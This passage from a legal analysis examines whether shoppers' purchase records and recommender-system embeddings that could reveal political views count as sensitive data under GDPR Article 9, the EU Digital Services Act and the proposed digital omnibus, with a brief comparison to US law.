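The judgment concerns the pharmacy's use of the orders, not Amazon's. But the court based its answer on what the data could reveal, so the same order would probably still be health data in Amazon's hands. The reasoning also seems to cover some products that are not medicines, such as containers for used needles, because their obvious medical use links the buyer to a condition in much the same way. Pickles have no such link to ethnicity, although the Amazon purchase study associated them with white customers.

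The court also held that national law may let competitors bring cases over GDPR violations, in addition to customers and regulators. A bookshop in Germany could therefore try to challenge a rival's use of data on political purchases, even if no customer had complained.

### What a partner's name reveals

The broad definition of sensitive data came from an earlier case unrelated to shopping. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers could often infer the declarant's sexual orientation from that name, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

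In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the Court of Justice of the EU held that data can be sensitive if they indirectly reveal any of the traits listed in Article 9, since otherwise the protection would be easy to undermine. The article refers to data "revealing" some traits, which fits indirect disclosure through deduction, and data "concerning" others, which seems to require a more direct link. The court declined to protect some traits less than others because of this difference in wording.

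The Lithuanian court had asked about political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation, but the Court of Justice's formal answer covers only sexual orientation. The reasoning applies at least as well to political opinions, because Article 9 already covers data "revealing" them, whereas for sexual orientation the Court had to interpret the word "concerning" broadly. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, a commentary by lawyers, also interprets the judgment as covering any information that may reveal political views.

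Under this reading, Article 9 clearly covers an order for a party membership pack, which reveals a political opinion about as plainly as an order for medicine reveals an illness. An order for a politician's memoir is less clear, because people also buy such books as presents or to criticise them. But after Lindenapotheke, a shop can't avoid Article 9 just by pointing out that the inference would sometimes be wrong.

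### A political leaning that nobody has read

A recommender's embedding is harder to classify. Suppose a shop stores 100 numbers for each customer, and someone who knew how a group of volunteers voted could use those numbers to predict how the customers vote, though nobody at the shop has tried. The numbers are personal data because the shop links them to accounts. Whether they reveal political opinions is disputed, and neither judgment settles the question.

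On one view, an attribute that is encoded and readable falls under Article 9 even if the shop doesn't use it in its recommendations. This argument starts with the word "revealing" in the article. In both cases, the court found it enough that someone could make the deduction, and did not ask whether anyone had. The shop's lack of interest in politics doesn't help it either, because the court held in Lindenapotheke that the seller's aim is irrelevant.

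The opposing argument is that nothing is revealed until someone makes the inference. The embedding has no column for politics, and someone can call a direction in it political only after comparing it with outside labels. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a similar view in its 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users, issued before either judgment. It said that holding data from which someone could infer a sensitive trait does not automatically trigger Article 9, but that a platform could rely on this only if it made no such inference and had taken measures to prevent one. A shop that has never looked for politics in its embeddings would meet the first condition but probably not the second.

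The strength of the inference is a better reason to distinguish the cases. In Lindenapotheke, the medicine was clearly linked to the illness, and the uncertainty was mostly about who would take it. With a juicer, the buyer's identity may be certain, but the link to politics is faint. A court could accept both judgments in full and still hold that a faint statistical association reveals nothing about a particular person.

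If faint associations did count, an embedding computed from purchases would be sensitive when a model could extract politics from it. Any political information in the embedding comes from the purchase records, so those records would probably be sensitive too, as would many records of names and addresses. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch criticizes how readily the court relies on the need for a "high level of protection", which the site calls the "all-purpose weapon" of data protection law. That principle doesn't help determine where the category of sensitive data should end.

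This objection has a partial answer. Training a recommender can make a scattered signal easy to extract, so a regulator could reasonably treat the embedding as more revealing than the receipts. But that would require a test of how easily or reliably someone could make the inference, and the court has not provided one.

Under the current case law, a retailer therefore has a weak defence if it argues only that it never stated an aim of inferring sensitive traits, and a stronger one if it can show that the purchases are poor evidence of those traits. A customer who buys party manifestos has a good claim that both the purchases and an embedding that reflects them are sensitive data. A customer who has bought only a kettle and some towels has a much weaker claim, even if the same model produced both customers' embeddings.

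### The regulators' dilemma

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who found the left-right direction in their reconstruction of X's recommender, argue that this direction blurs the distinction between active and passive profiling. Profiling is active when a company sets out to classify people, for example by predicting their party, and passive when a system arranges people by politics as a side effect of another task. They consider X's recommender an example of passive profiling, and argue that regulators face problems whether or not they apply Article 9 to it.

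If the law covers such profiles, regulators have to decide how accurate a political representation must be before it counts as a political opinion, and many existing AI systems may be illegal. If it doesn't, a platform could use the researchers' technique to find the political direction, target people along it, and claim to comply with the law.

Setting the threshold would be difficult even with perfect measurements. Suppose a shop has a million customers, 20,000 of whom buy political books. A model predicts the politics of those 20,000 correctly 95 per cent of the time, but is right about only 55 per cent of the others. Its overall accuracy is about 56 per cent, barely better than a coin toss between two parties. A threshold for the whole system would probably exempt the shop, although its data reveal the politics of thousands of people. Applying the threshold to each customer would protect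 those people, but the shop would have to estimate everyone's politics to find out whom it applied to.

Even checking the overall accuracy requires political labels, which Article 9 itself protects, so the shop would need its volunteers' explicit consent.

The other half of the dilemma is less convincing as stated. Once a platform has identified the political direction and begun targeting people along it, it is profiling them deliberately. Even a narrow reading of Article 9 that required an intended inference would cover this.

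A harder case would arise if a party gave a platform a list of 5,000 supporters and asked it to show an advertisement to the 100,000 users with the most similar embeddings. The platform could do this without computing anyone's position from left to right, yet the audience would probably lean towards the party. A rule that applied only after someone had labelled users by their politics would not cover this.

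Bouchaud and Ramaciotti raise a similar problem with proxies. Allowing platforms to use permitted attributes that closely track politics would let them choose attributes for that reason, but banning everything that tracks politics would make common machine-learning methods unlawful. They suggest that platforms could comply by removing political information from the embeddings. This is safer to treat as a precaution than as a complete defence, because removal often leaves traces that a stronger probe can detect.

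### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms directly, and its strictest duties apply to the largest ones. The threshold is 45 million users in the EU, or a tenth of the population, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025). The European Commission designated Amazon's store as a "very large online platform" in April 2023, and Amazon sued to have the designation annulled.

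The EU's General Court dismissed Amazon's challenge to its designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 19 November 2025. It was the second such ruling, after the fashion retailer Zalando lost a similar challenge that September (King and Van Standen, *Amazon v Commission*, 2025). The judges rejected Amazon's argument that large marketplaces don't pose the risks that justify the stricter rules. Amazon said it intended to appeal (AFP, *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules*, 2025). It must still meet the DSA's toughest requirements on transparency, data access and recommenders (MLex, *Amazon rightly subject to DSA’s strictest obligations, EU court says*, 2025).

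Article 26 of the Digital Services Act bans all but the smallest platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR. Unlike the GDPR, it makes no exception for users who consent. The ban covers paid placements but not ordinary recommendations. If a shop used a customer's inferred politics to choose a conservative memoir to display beside a jacket, the ban would apply only when the publisher had paid for the space. Otherwise, only the GDPR's rules on sensitive data would restrict the choice.

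The ban also makes the dispute over embeddings more serious. If an embedding counts as sensitive data whenever someone could extract a shopper's politics from it, a platform that uses such embeddings to rank sponsored products may be violating the ban, even with shoppers' consent. Amazon's pages carry so many sponsored products that this could affect much of what shoppers see.

Under Article 38, very large platforms must also let people use each recommender without profiling. Amazon asked the General Court to suspend this duty while its case was pending, but the court's president refused in September 2023. The option prevents a shop from using someone's history to choose their recommendations, but the links between products can still reflect other buyers' politics. A shop can base an "also bought" list on the page a visitor is viewing, without any information about the visitor. Bouchaud and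 Çetin's audit of French bookshops found clusters of conspiracy-theory and politically skewed books in recommendations made this way. Someone who opts out of profiling could still see a conservative memoir recommended on a jacket's product page because of what other people bought.

Article 34 requires a yearly assessment of the risks that a platform's design poses to society, including risks to privacy, data protection, elections and public debate. The assessment must examine the platform's recommenders. If it finds a serious risk, the platform has to reduce it, for example by changing the recommender. An assessment could therefore cover the filter effect's impact on public debate even if no customer's data counted as sensitive under Article 9.

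An independent auditor, paid by the platform, must then check every year that the platform has met its duties. Platforms must publish their assessments and audit reports but can remove confidential information. These reports don't replace the tests described earlier. For instance, an auditor can confirm that Amazon offers recommendations without profiling and never test whether the default recommender's embeddings reveal shoppers' politics. The DSA also doesn't require platforms to run any particular test for sensitive attributes.

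The Commission can ask for more than the public reports contain. In July 2024 it asked Amazon for details about the inputs and signals its recommenders use, how customers can opt out of profiling, and its risk assessment. A request for information does not mean the Commission has found a violation.

Outside researchers may learn more through Article 40, which gives approved researchers access to a very large platform's internal data to study risks to society. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Researchers could ask Amazon for records of what it recommended to different groups of customers, which would avoid many of the problems with test accounts. They would still need political labels for those customers. To measure any effect on purchases, they would also need Amazon to run an experiment or share the results of an earlier one.

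### The digital omnibus

The Commission has proposed changing the GDPR in a package called the digital omnibus. A draft that leaked in early November 2025 would have restricted Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. This would have largely reversed C-184/20 and probably excluded an embedding that nobody had interpreted. The Commission dropped this restriction before publishing its official proposal on 19 November.

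The official proposal instead added an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite efforts to keep them out. A company that found such data would have to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company would have to stop the system from using the data to produce outputs and prevent others from obtaining the data. These duties correspond closely to the distinction between encoded, readable and used attributes. A shop that couldn't remove politics from its embeddings could keep them, but would have to stop politics from affecting its recommendations and keep outsiders from accessing the embeddings.

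It is unclear whether the exception would fit a recommender in practice. The wording seems meant for stray items, such as a medical detail in a collection of web pages, which an engineer can find and delete. A recommender can learn a political direction from millions of purchases, none of which is the sensitive item. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a presentation on the package, the scope of the exception for "incidental or residual" sensitive data needs to be clearer.

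The Council, which represents the member states, has since weakened some of the proposed changes. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text that dropped a narrower definition of personal data. The Council kept the existing definition in the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October 2026, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The definition matters for shops that pass embeddings to other companies under code numbers instead of names, because Article 9 would not cover data that no longer counted as personal. The position would also let companies use sensitive data to train AI models, subject to safeguards.

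Another part of the Council's text treats the use of personal data for AI as a legitimate interest. The privacy campaign group noyb's *AI* (2026) describes this as letting companies do almost anything with personal data "in the context of AI". That description goes too far for political opinions, because a legitimate interest satisfies only the GDPR's general requirement of a legal basis, and a company using sensitive data would also need one of Article 9's exceptions. The change would matter more for purchases that reveal nothing sensitive, so a shop would gain more by arguing that its embeddings fall into that group. People would keep their right to object, as Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) explains.

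None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree its position before it can negotiate with the Council, and Rudl reported in October that Parliament expected to do so in February. By 7 December 2026, Parliament's talks had been paused because of divisions within its largest party group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a report by the Swedish business association Svenskt Näringsliv. Until the institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 9 and the court's broad reading of it still apply.

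### Sensitive inferences in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 9. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and in December 2024 it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling information about people's health decisions and political activities that the company had inferred from their locations. California treats inferences used to build a consumer's profile as personal information, but its list of sensitive data omits political opinions. Its right to limit the use of sensitive data also doesn't apply when a company handles the data for purposes other than inferring characteristics, so intent matters there, unlike in Lindenapotheke. Washington State's My Health My Data Act explicitly covers health information that companies infer from other data, including with machine learning. The state attorney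 general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that calculated a pregnancy score from shoppers' purchases. The act would therefore protect the score as health data even though the purchases were ordinary, but it gives no such protection to a political score.
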